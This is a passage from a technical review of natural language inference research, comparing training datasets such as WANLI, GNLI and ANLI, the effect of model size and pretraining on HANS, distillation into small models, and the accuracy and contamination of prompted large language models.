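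A model trained on MultiNLI and ANLI scores 53.84% on ANLI's test set, and one trained on WANLI scores 41.12%. These scores aren't comparable because only the first model trained on pairs from the same collection as the test. Training on the matching collection helps on WANLI's test set too, where RoBERTa scores 75.40% after training on WANLI and 63.85% after training on ANLI.

MultiNLI and WANLI both come from outside ANLI, so WANLI's lead of almost nine points over MultiNLI on that test is more informative. But MultiNLI is at a disadvantage, because ANLI's examples were written to fool models trained on it. T5-base, which was not one of those models, gained nearly as much when trained on WANLI instead of MultiNLI, rising from 30.56% to 38.22%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on using RoBERTa, though T5 may learn some of the same mistakes from MultiNLI as the target models did.

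Training on WANLI alone also lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI's matched set from 90.3% to 80.2%. Training on both datasets keeps it at 89.9% but loses most of the gain on HANS.

### Why might WANLI help?

Choosing ambiguous examples explains only part of WANLI's success. Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the most ambiguous MultiNLI pairs, matching the size of WANLI. The model scored 74.93% on HANS, about four points better than with random MultiNLI pairs but 14 points worse than with WANLI. Something in the generation, filtering or labelling must account for the rest of the gain. They couldn't afford to rebuild the dataset without each stage in turn, so nobody knows which stage matters most.

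The labelling guidelines may partly explain WANLI's results. Under them, "X knows that Y" entails Y, "X said that Y" doesn't, and "if X, then Y" entails neither X nor Y. HANS tests exactly these distinctions in its constituent pairs. The guidelines also count a statement followed by a question as an entailment if the statement answers the question. QNLI, another of the test sets, uses the same rule, and RoBERTa's accuracy on it rose from 52.69% with MultiNLI to 81.40% with WANLI. Clear rules are a benefit of careful human labelling, but a human-written dataset could have them too. Liu and colleagues also modelled the guidelines partly on Diagnostics, so that set isn't a neutral test either.

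WANLI also has flaws. Only 15% of its training pairs are contradictions, although the seeds were balanced, because contradictions were harder for GPT-3 to imitate. Annotators often disagreed about the labels, and when they did, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. When two of the researchers relabelled 80 disputed pairs, they agreed only 49% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs are ambiguous.

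WANLI also contains fewer of the known artefacts, but some new ones. With the labels balanced, a fastText classifier scored 41.6% from the hypothesis alone, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI. It scored 42.9% from the premise alone, whereas in MultiNLI's design the premise alone can't predict the label better than chance, because each premise comes with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" are linked to particular labels for no obvious reason. GPT-3's text is narrower geographically, with 46% of place mentions in the United States, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

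### GNLI: no human labels

In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) also had a language model assign the labels. They wanted training data from kinds of text that existing datasets lack, such as product reviews, recipes, legal documents and forum posts.

Hosseini and colleagues showed a large model, FLAN-PaLM 2, 18 short texts from eight domains and asked it to invent more domains. They chose from its suggestions to make a list of 38, including the original eight. The model then wrote premises for each domain, half of them short and half a paragraph long. A second model, with 540 billion parameters, wrote a hypothesis for each premise and then a label. They had adapted this model to the task using MultiNLI, by training only a short sequence of numbers placed before its input.

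The result, GNLI, has 684,929 examples with nearly balanced labels. Three of the researchers checked 500 of them. The machine's label matched theirs on 80% of the examples where at least two of them agreed, and on 90% of those where all three agreed. A smaller model with three billion parameters produced poor hypotheses, which were often just part of the premise or the premise with a negation added. Training on these would have taught models the familiar heuristics.

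GNLI was tested on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets in which a model must judge whether a text is consistent with its source. Many of the texts are machine-written summaries or replies in conversations. The score is the percent chance that the model rates a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50.

| T5 size (parameters) | MultiNLI | ANLI | WANLI | All three together | GNLI |
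|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million) | 63.48 | 51.77 | 65.21 | 65.33 | 72.06 |
| Large (770 million) | 77.84 | 81.46 | 79.72 | 82.20 | 84.72 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 82.79 | 82.98 | 83.72 | 85.69 | 85.75 |

GNLI beats the best single alternative by 6.85 points for the small model, 3.26 for the large one and 2.03 for the largest, but it is also much larger than any of the alternatives. The three older datasets combined are a fairer comparison, with about 657,000 training pairs to GNLI's 671,000. Against them, GNLI's lead is 6.7 points for the small model, 2.5 for the large one and practically zero for the largest. One plausible reason is that the small T5 gains most from the knowledge contained in GNLI's examples, which a 540-billion-parameter model wrote.

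The ranking of ANLI and WANLI also changes with model size. The small T5 learns almost nothing useful from ANLI, perhaps because the examples are too hard for it. The large T5 does better with ANLI than with WANLI, but the largest does slightly worse.

TRUE wasn't designed to expose shortcuts, but one of its 11 datasets, PAWS, has sentence pairs with high word overlap. Training on GNLI never gives the best score on PAWS. The largest T5 scores 87.10 there after training on GNLI, 87.29 after WANLI and 89.95 after all three older datasets. So GNLI's lead seems to come more from covering varied text than from weakening the overlap heuristic. For fact-checking alone, data made for that purpose works better still. The largest T5 averages 88.06 on TRUE after training on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written summaries with machine-assigned labels.

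### What happens when a language model follows SNLI's instructions?

Language models can produce much stronger artefacts than people when both write hypotheses from the same instructions. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions and a third of its training captions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI.

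GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by placing people in a swimming pool. The word "swimming" appears in 16,281 of its training hypotheses, and 92% of those are contradictions. These make up about a third of all its contradictions, while "sleeping" appears in about 3% of SNLI's. A classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own, so GPT-4 had exaggerated many of the same patterns that give away the label.

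Incorrect labels weren't the cause, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. The datasets also repeated gender stereotypes, for example linking women with baking and shopping, and men with suits and sport.

The models answered each prompt without access to their earlier answers, so unlike SNLI's workers, they couldn't take into account that they had already used the pool thousands of times. WANLI avoided much of this repetition by showing GPT-3 a different group of examples for each seed and then filtering the results. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and no filter, and didn't test whether models trained on both premise and hypothesis became less robust.

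Zhang and Pavlick used HANS to test the effect of training on pairs written by a Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate MultiNLI. About 92% of its pairs with full word overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in their count of MultiNLI. Further training on these pairs didn't consistently lower a second Llama model's HANS score, but training on the same number of original MultiNLI pairs usually helped more or did less harm. Simply imitating MultiNLI therefore seems to preserve the overlap heuristic without making it much worse.

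### Later generated data: difficulty matters

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then replaced up to 1,500 of those with generated pairs, keeping the amount of training data fixed. To reduce wrong labels, they kept a generated pair only if eight separate predictions of its label agreed. The harder test sets include all three rounds of ANLI, and the easier ones include MultiNLI.

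| Model | Training data | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | SNLI only | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | With short, simple pairs | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | With long, complex pairs | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SNLI only | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With short, simple pairs | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With long, complex pairs | 68.7% | 83.5% |
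| Command R | SNLI only | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Command R | With short, simple pairs | 56.5% | 83.6% |
| Command R | With long, complex pairs | 58.2% | 83.8% |

Training on simple generated pairs raised scores on the easier test sets but lowered them on the harder ones. About half of GPT-4o mini's 3.7-point gain on the easier sets came from one dataset of science questions. Training on complex pairs, which have four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depend on several parts of the premise, raised scores on the harder sets for two of the three models.

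When Stacey and colleagues instead swapped in human-written SNLI pairs on which GPT-4o mini's predictions were least certain, the model averaged 61.1% on the harder sets, about the same as with the complex generated pairs. The improvement therefore didn't require machine writing, and choosing difficult examples may matter more than who writes them. The researchers didn't try swapping in ANLI examples, so the experiment can't show whether generated or adversarial data works better.

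Other recent work uses generated text to target known artefacts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a training mixture made up of one quarter SNLI examples with telltale two-word phrases, one quarter machine-edited versions of those examples, and one half random SNLI pairs.

### What would a fair comparison need?

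ANLI is not the strongest example of adversarial data collection. By the end of a 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, adversarial data trained better models than ordinary human-written data, even though about 10% fewer adversarial examples passed verification. Nobody has compared WANLI's method with adversarial data collected over that many rounds.

Their experiment would be a good starting point because all the writers worked from the same premises. Another group could review hypotheses drafted by a language model, with the same labelling rules and budget as the others. The budget matters because checking text costs far more than generating it. GPT-3's text for WANLI cost $678, while two reviews of each pair, at 12 cents per review, come to about $28,500.

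## How much did larger pretrained models repair after fine-tuning?

Larger pretrained models lose far less accuracy than BERT-base when they are trained on either SNLI or MultiNLI and tested on the other. The best of them get nearly all of HANS's lexical overlap pairs right but still get many of its subsequence and constituent pairs wrong. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), even an 11-billion-parameter model trained on MultiNLI scores 18 points lower than the same model trained on ANLI.

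### From 60 million to 11 billion parameters

The cleanest test of model size is to keep the training set fixed and change only the model. Hosseini and colleagues did this with T5 models of several sizes, all pretrained on the same text.

| Trained on | Tested on | 60 million | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 83.4% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| MultiNLI | WANLI | 56.5% | 63.6% | 65.9% |
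| MultiNLI | ANLI | 31.3% | 40.2% | 55.4% |
| ANLI | ANLI | 48.3% | 63.6% | 73.4% |
| ANLI | MultiNLI | 70.4% | 86.9% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement from the last increase in size does not show up on MultiNLI's own test set. Going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters added 1.3 points on MultiNLI and 15.2 on ANLI.

Yet the target drop on ANLI, the shortfall against a model of the same size trained on ANLI, did not shrink as the models grew. It was 17.0 points for the smallest T5, 23.4 for the middle one and 17.9 for the largest, because the ANLI-trained models improved with size too. But if we count only accuracy above the 33% expected from guessing, training on MultiNLI gave the smallest model none of the gain it got from training on ANLI, the middle one 23% of it and the largest 55%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the habits of the people who wrote ANLI's examples,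 which a model can learn only from ANLI.

In the other direction, the smallest model scored 13.0 points lower on MultiNLI when trained on ANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, but the largest scored only 2.1 points lower. This may overstate how well T5 transfers from ANLI to MultiNLI, because its pretraining included labelled examples from many tasks, including MultiNLI.

The same calculation isn't possible for WANLI because there is no reliable target score. After training on WANLI itself, the middle T5 scored 92.1% and the largest only 86.5%. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reported 78.3% for a T5 of the same size trained on the same set.

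Gupta's team fine-tuned 19 models ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI scored at best 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on ANLI's three rounds. The average of these scores, weighted by round size, is 56%, almost the same as the largest T5's score in the table.

Transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI improved much more. T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 90.2% on SNLI after training on MultiNLI and 92.1% after training on SNLI, a target drop of 2.0 points. BERT-base had a target drop of 10.0 points. Transfer to SICK, whose labels follow a different convention, barely improved.

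### HANS improves only above a certain size

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned a series of BERT models on MultiNLI, the smallest with 4.4 million parameters, along with RoBERTa and ALBERT, a version of BERT that reuses its weights in every layer. They trained each model with the standard code from a popular software library and again with their own code. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with up to 20 passes through the data. The last column shows their scores.

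| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI, standard code | HANS, standard code | HANS, own code | HANS, up to 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 72.3% | 51.0% | 52.3% | – |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 76.5% | 50.4% | 51.1% | – |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 79.6% | 51.0% | 52.0% | – |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
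| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1% | 66.6% | 69.2% | – |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.1% | 70.6% | 70.5% | – |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rises by 15 points while accuracy on HANS stays close to 50%. HANS accuracy starts to rise only with BERT-base or BERT-large, depending on the code. The number of parameters can't explain this threshold, though, since ALBERT-base has about as many as BERT-mini and scores around 16 points higher. ALBERT-base passes each sentence through as many layers as BERT-base, so the amount of processing may matter more than the number of separate weights.

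The training code mattered almost as much as size. BERT-base averaged 54% with one codebase and 69% with the other, though its MultiNLI accuracy barely differed. Anyone comparing a small model from one paper with a large model from another could easily mistake a difference in code for an effect of size.

A model can also score in the high seventies overall while getting little more than half of the non-entailed pairs right. If it scores 78% overall and gets every entailed pair right, its accuracy on the non-entailed half is 2 × 78 − 100 = 56%. This is the minimum, because any mistakes on the entailed half would mean a higher score on the other half. For RoBERTa-large's best score in the table, the minimum is 64%.

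### Which parts of HANS did larger models repair?

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports results for both halves of the lexical overlap pairs. Each result is the median of six MultiNLI training runs per model, with different seeds and learning rates. The last column is the average of the two halves.

| Model | Passes through the data | MultiNLI | Entailed overlap | Non-entailed overlap | Average |
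|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

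RoBERTa-large nearly solved these pairs without rejecting valid hypotheses. BERT-base's average accuracy rose by only about two points with longer training, although its measured reliance on overlap fell sharply. Bandel and colleagues measure this reliance by subtracting accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from accuracy on the entailed ones, and for BERT-base the difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points. A model that guessed at random would score zero on this measure, so a smaller difference doesn't have to mean better predictions. Since its average accuracy barely changed, BERT-base mainly learned to answer "entailment" less often. It averaged 75.8% on the overlap pairs in Tu and colleagues' experiment, so the poor result here may be due to the choice of learning rates.

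Progress on the other two heuristics was slower. Tu's team found that RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the overlap pairs, 70.0% on the constituent pairs and 63.9% on the subsequence pairs, counting both halves. The best scores that Gupta and colleagues found among accurate models were 98.9%, 71.2% and 70.3%. If those models got every entailed pair right, as RoBERTa-large nearly did for overlap, they got only 42% of the non-entailed constituent pairs and 41% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right. (Their table also gives 98.9% as the best score on HANS as a whole. This must be a mistake, because no model's overall score can exceed the average of the three best scores, which is 80%.)

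Better training data may help where a larger model didn't. When Gupta's team trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI instead, the model did at least about as well on each of the three parts of HANS as on WANLI's own test set.

### Was it size or pretraining?

Comparing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base shows the effect of better pretraining at almost the same size. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large shows the effect of size with the same pretraining text. The table gives the gains on HANS in the three experiments above.

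| Change from BERT-base | Standard code | Own code | Up to 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the parameters (BERT-large) | +18.1 points | +8.8 points | +8.9 points |
| Better pretraining (RoBERTa-base) | +19.1 points | +8.7 points | +11.6 points |
| Both (RoBERTa-large) | +26.0 points | +13.1 points | +14.6 points |

Better pretraining helped about as much as tripling the number of parameters. Doing both helped less than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes partly repair the same errors. RoBERTa's pretraining changed more than the amount of text, so we can't attribute its gain to the extra text alone.

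Results from later models strengthen the evidence that pretraining matters. In Gupta's experiments, DeBERTa-v3-base scored 98.5% on the overlap pairs after training on MultiNLI, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 98.9% after training on SNLI. DeBERTa-v3-base has 184 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. On ANLI, however, T5's scores kept rising with size even though the pretraining text stayed the same.

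Bandel's team argue that the benefit of size begins in pretraining. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better, on 3,000 sentences that the models hadn't seen. On improbable sentences, perplexity was 15% lower for large BERT than for base BERT, and 33% lower for large RoBERTa than for base RoBERTa. On probable sentences, the differences were only 4% and 8%. They suggest that larger models are better at learning rare patterns, including the rare MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. This is plausible, but predicting improbable sentences in a book is a different ability from learning from counterexamples to a heuristic, and nobody tested whether one leads to the other.

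Freezing a model's pretrained weights made HANS scores worse, even though it prevents any damage that fine-tuning might do to what the model learned in pretraining. Bhargava and colleagues froze these weights and trained only small added modules, called adapters. BERT-large fell from 72.0% to 57.2% and RoBERTa-base from 73.1% to 57.2%. They ran each adapter experiment only once, but the drops are much larger than the usual variation between seeds for these models. So even if fine-tuning damages larger models less, preserving the pretrained weights isn't enough, and a model has to learn from MultiNLI how to use what it learned in pretraining.

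### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues propose that pretraining works by helping a model learn from the few training pairs that contradict a heuristic. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they matched words more strictly. By either count, these pairs are less than 0.2% of the training data.

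To test the idea, Tu's team removed non-entailed pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest, then trained BERT and RoBERTa models on the remaining data. For comparison, they removed the same number of pairs at random.

Removing high-overlap pairs steadily lowered accuracy on HANS, while removing random pairs made no difference. After 6.4% of the data (about 25,000 pairs) had been removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than a BERT without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Pretraining alone therefore hadn't taught these models to reject misleading overlap.

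This experiment shows that the counterexamples matter, but removing them both takes away the pairs from which a model could learn that word order matters and makes the overlap heuristic more accurate on the remaining data. Using grammar learned in pretraining would then help a model even less during fine-tuning. Removing high-overlap entailments as well, so that overlap predicted the label no better than before, would help separate the two effects.

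The idea also explains why longer training helps. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Researchers who end training when MultiNLI accuracy levels off may do so before the model has learned these pairs.

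It also fits the uneven progress across heuristics. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples involve lexical overlap. Only about 110 involve the subsequence and constituent heuristics together, and the larger models still do badly on those parts of HANS.

More pretraining doesn't help much if the counterexamples are too few or too hard to learn from. Tu's team also trained models to recognise paraphrases, using question pairs that included 247 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. On PAWS, a test with high word overlap, RoBERTa-large scored only 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for BERT-base. When the team trained models directly on each challenge set, they quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had trouble reaching 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as those in HANS, and their grammar is more complex.

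Related data can partly make up for weaker pretraining. Training BERT-base on SNLI and paraphrase data alongside MultiNLI raised its accuracy on the overlap pairs from 75.8% to 89.5%, slightly above RoBERTa-base's 88.5%. The added data barely helped on the subsequence pairs and didn't improve RoBERTa-base's overall score on HANS.

### Thirty billion parameters and 128 examples

If models learn to resist the heuristics from counterexamples, even a very large model should do badly on HANS when its training data has none. Boglioni and colleagues came close to testing this in 2025 by fine-tuning OPT and OLMo2 models on only 128 pairs, none of them labeled neutral. By Zhang and Pavlick's count, MultiNLI has 172 contradictions with full word overlap, so fewer than one in ten random samples of 128 pairs would include any.

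| Model | HANS after 128 MultiNLI pairs | HANS after 128 SNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 52.7% | 61.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 61.5% | 66.7% |

OPT with 30 billion parameters scored at least 12 points lower than BERT-large, which is about one-ninetieth the size but was trained on all of MultiNLI.

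Size still seems to help a little when the training data has no counterexamples, although the scores are averages of three runs that often differed by several points. The clearest case is OLMo2, which scored 66.7% after training on SNLI. That score might reflect a better grasp of grammar from pretraining, but HANS has been online since 2019, and Boglioni's team couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test sets. The weak result for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 is easier to explain, since it scored only 61.2% on MultiNLI and had hardly learned the task.

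Large models do better with somewhat more data. The Llama and Qwen models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs scored well above BERT-base's usual result on the non-entailed half of HANS, even though, by Tu's count, a random 1,000 pairs would contain only about two counterexamples.

### Do small models inherit the improvement?

Many applications can't run a large model, so developers often use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each label. In September 2026, Kannangara and Dutta's *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* tested distillation with two students trained on MultiNLI, a 71-million-parameter DeBERTa-v3 and a 494-million-parameter Qwen2.5.

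With standard distillation, both student models scored only about 52% on HANS, similar to BERT-base in 2019. Kannangara and Dutta then tried a method meant to pass on only the teacher's reliable answers.

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each training pair in several ways without changing its label. For example, it lowers the word overlap, adds an irrelevant negation or switches between active and passive voice.
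2. The teacher labels every version. Its average disagreement with itself across pairs of versions is Dᵢ.
3. The student trains on all the versions, but the teacher's probabilities for example i get a weight proportional to exp(−Dᵢ/τ), where τ controls how strongly disagreement counts. If the teacher's answer changes with the wording, the student copies it less.

| Student | Training | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI |
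|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard distillation | 82.0% | 52.3% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | With rewritten pairs | 85.3% | 61.0% | 80.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | With rewritten pairs and weights | 84.7% | 61.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Standard distillation | 81.9% | 51.7% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | With rewritten pairs | 82.5% | 52.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | With rewritten pairs and weights | 83.2% | 55.0% | 80.6% |

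For DeBERTa-v3, nearly all of the gain on HANS came from the rewritten pairs. The weights added half a point, which is less than the variation between seeds. This isn't surprising, because the weights were nearly equal, averaging 0.87 in a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI pairs, with none below 0.5. The weights helped Qwen2.5 more, adding about two points on HANS and nearly four on SNLI, but its HANS score stayed low.

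More training data helped more than the weights did. With the full method, going from 5,000 to 50,000 MultiNLI pairs raised DeBERTa-v3's score on HANS from 52.0% to 68.2% and Qwen2.5's from 53.2% to 66.2%, while their scores on SNLI rose by only about three points. A larger sample contains more natural counterexamples and more rewritten pairs, some of which GPT-4.1-mini wrote specifically to break grammatical shortcuts, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

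The question in the paper's title also remains open for HANS, because Kannangara and Dutta don't report the teachers' scores on it. The students' scores near 50% could mean that distillation lost the teachers' robustness, or that the teachers also scored near 50% and had little robustness to transfer.

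## How well do prompted large language models do, and how much of the remaining error lies in the labels?

With only a written prompt, good language models now get about 90% of MultiNLI right and 82% to 88% of HANS. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), accuracy in one of the better published results falls from 80% in round 1 to 66% in round 3. Doubtful labels explain much of the remaining error on MultiNLI but little of it on HANS or ANLI.

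A prompted model receives a description of the task, sometimes with a few solved examples, and answers without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI, by contrast, teaches a model the task along with the annotators' idea of "neutral" and the dataset's artefacts. A prompted model hasn't had that training, so its failures on HANS can't be explained by MultiNLI having too few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic.

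But there are two new problems. SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS have been online for years, so a model may have seen the test pairs and their labels during pretraining. And a model that has never seen a dataset's labels may reason well but still lose points because it distinguishes neutral from contradiction differently than the dataset does.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

GPT-3 scored low on ANLI when OpenAI released it in 2020, and its developers concluded that NLI was hard for general-purpose language models. Most developers then stopped reporting NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found no other major release paper that reported them, and examined whether the old test sets were still useful.

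They tested six base models, which are pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. Three came from Meta's Llama 3.1 series, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three came from Mistral. Each prompt presented the premise, the hypothesis and the possible labels as a multiple-choice question. The model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability.

Without solved examples, all six models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example helped a lot, the gains became small after three or four, and they stopped at around ten. The examples probably show a model what the question is and what the three labels mean, since so few can hardly teach it that "sleeping" usually signals a contradiction in SNLI.

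The larger models reached 80% to 90% on some of the test sets. On the development set for ANLI's third round they did far better than a fine-tuned BERT, but none got above 70%.

Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch to see when they learn the task. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and overtook the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS after two trillion tokens. The released Llama model of the same size does better, so small models may just need much longer pretraining.

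### Have the models already seen the answers?

The same two models allowed a check for contamination, since Madaan and colleagues knew exactly what text had gone into them. For each test example, they measured the share of its tokens that belonged to a run of eight also found in the pretraining text. They then set a threshold, counted every example above it as contaminated, and calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on all examples − accuracy on the uncontaminated examples

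The estimated gain from contamination, meaning a model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on clean examples, was close to zero at nearly every threshold. HANS had almost no matches with the training data. SNLI and MultiNLI had many, probably because their premises come from public text, but that text doesn't reveal the label. Nearly every ANLI example had some match, so at the strictest threshold too few clean examples remained for a reliable estimate.

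The check is decent evidence that ordinary web text doesn't reveal the answers, but weaker evidence about any particular commercial model. It didn't cover the six released models, whose training data may differ. The smaller of the two models it covered scored at chance on three of the sets, so there was no inflated score to find on those sets. Developers also often train models to follow instructions on collections of older datasets, and a model could learn MultiNLI's labels much more directly from those than from web text.

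### Newer models on HANS and ANLI

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent scores in *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*. They prompted Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models to reason step by step before choosing a label. To fit the models on small graphics cards, they stored the weights at lower precision, which lowered the smallest model's scores by about three points on average. The last row shows the largest model after extra training.

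| Model | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | HANS overlap | HANS subsequence | HANS constituent | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.4% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 73.2% | 63.9% | 56.8% | 89.3% | 78.3% | 93.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 79.8% | 70.8% | 66.1% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| 32 billion, after training on ANLI | 83.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 98.2% | 77.8% | 92.4% | 88.1% |

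The prompted 32-billion-parameter model gets 72% of ANLI right, averaged over the three rounds and weighted by size. The largest T5 scored 55% after training on MultiNLI and 73% after training on ANLI. On MultiNLI, however, the prompted model is about eight points behind the largest T5. Miralles-González and colleagues think fine-tuned models do better on SNLI and MultiNLI because they have learned spurious correlations that help there. This is probably part of the reason, but fine-tuned models have also legitimately learned where the annotators drew the line between labels.

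All three Qwen models do worse in each successive round of ANLI, even though its writers weren't trying to fool any Qwen model. So the later rounds' examples are harder in general, not just for RoBERTa, or their labels are less clear.

The HANS score for each heuristic covers both entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the 32-billion-parameter model must have got at least 82% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, 52% of the subsequence pairs and 92% of the constituent pairs. It nearly solved the constituent pairs, on which large fine-tuned models still did badly. It scored lowest on the subsequence pairs, as did GPT-4 in Yuan and colleagues' tests. One reason may be that they include sentences such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which people can misread too.

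Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) report newer scores for ANLI's third round in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They studied whether a prompt of limited length should contain many short examples or a few long ones. Their scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 60.5 | 64.1 |
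| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 60.0 | 66.8 |

Adding examples to the prompt raises scores by 2.4 to 6.8 points here. The true benefit is probably smaller, because each figure in the last column is the best result from many combinations of example length and number. Phi-4-mini did best with one long example and Gemma's small model with 55 short ones, which looks more like noise than a general pattern in how prompts work.

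None of these models is among the strongest available in 2026. Scores on HANS or ANLI for the newest reasoning models are hard to find, though *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ANLI. There is too little evidence to say whether the best current models still fail on these sets or have solved them.

### What did training on ANLI add?

The last row of the Qwen table comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from a score. Miralles-González and colleagues used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each training pair, the model writes four answers, each with its reasoning. Answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the training signal is

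Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the four answers)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. If one of four answers is correct, it gets a signal of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempt. If all four are correct, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore trained only on examples from ANLI's third round that the 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong in a first pass. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

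The method doesn't need anybody to write model explanations, so it could use ANLI. It raised the largest model's score by 6.1 points on round 3, but the test there resembles the training data. HANS is a better test of what carried over, and the results there show that the method did not correct the heuristics in general. The largest model's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the overlap pairs and 1.9 on the subsequence pairs, but fell by 3.5 on the constituent pairs. The two smaller models got slightly worse on both the subsequence and constituent pairs.

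### Does a graph of the meaning help?

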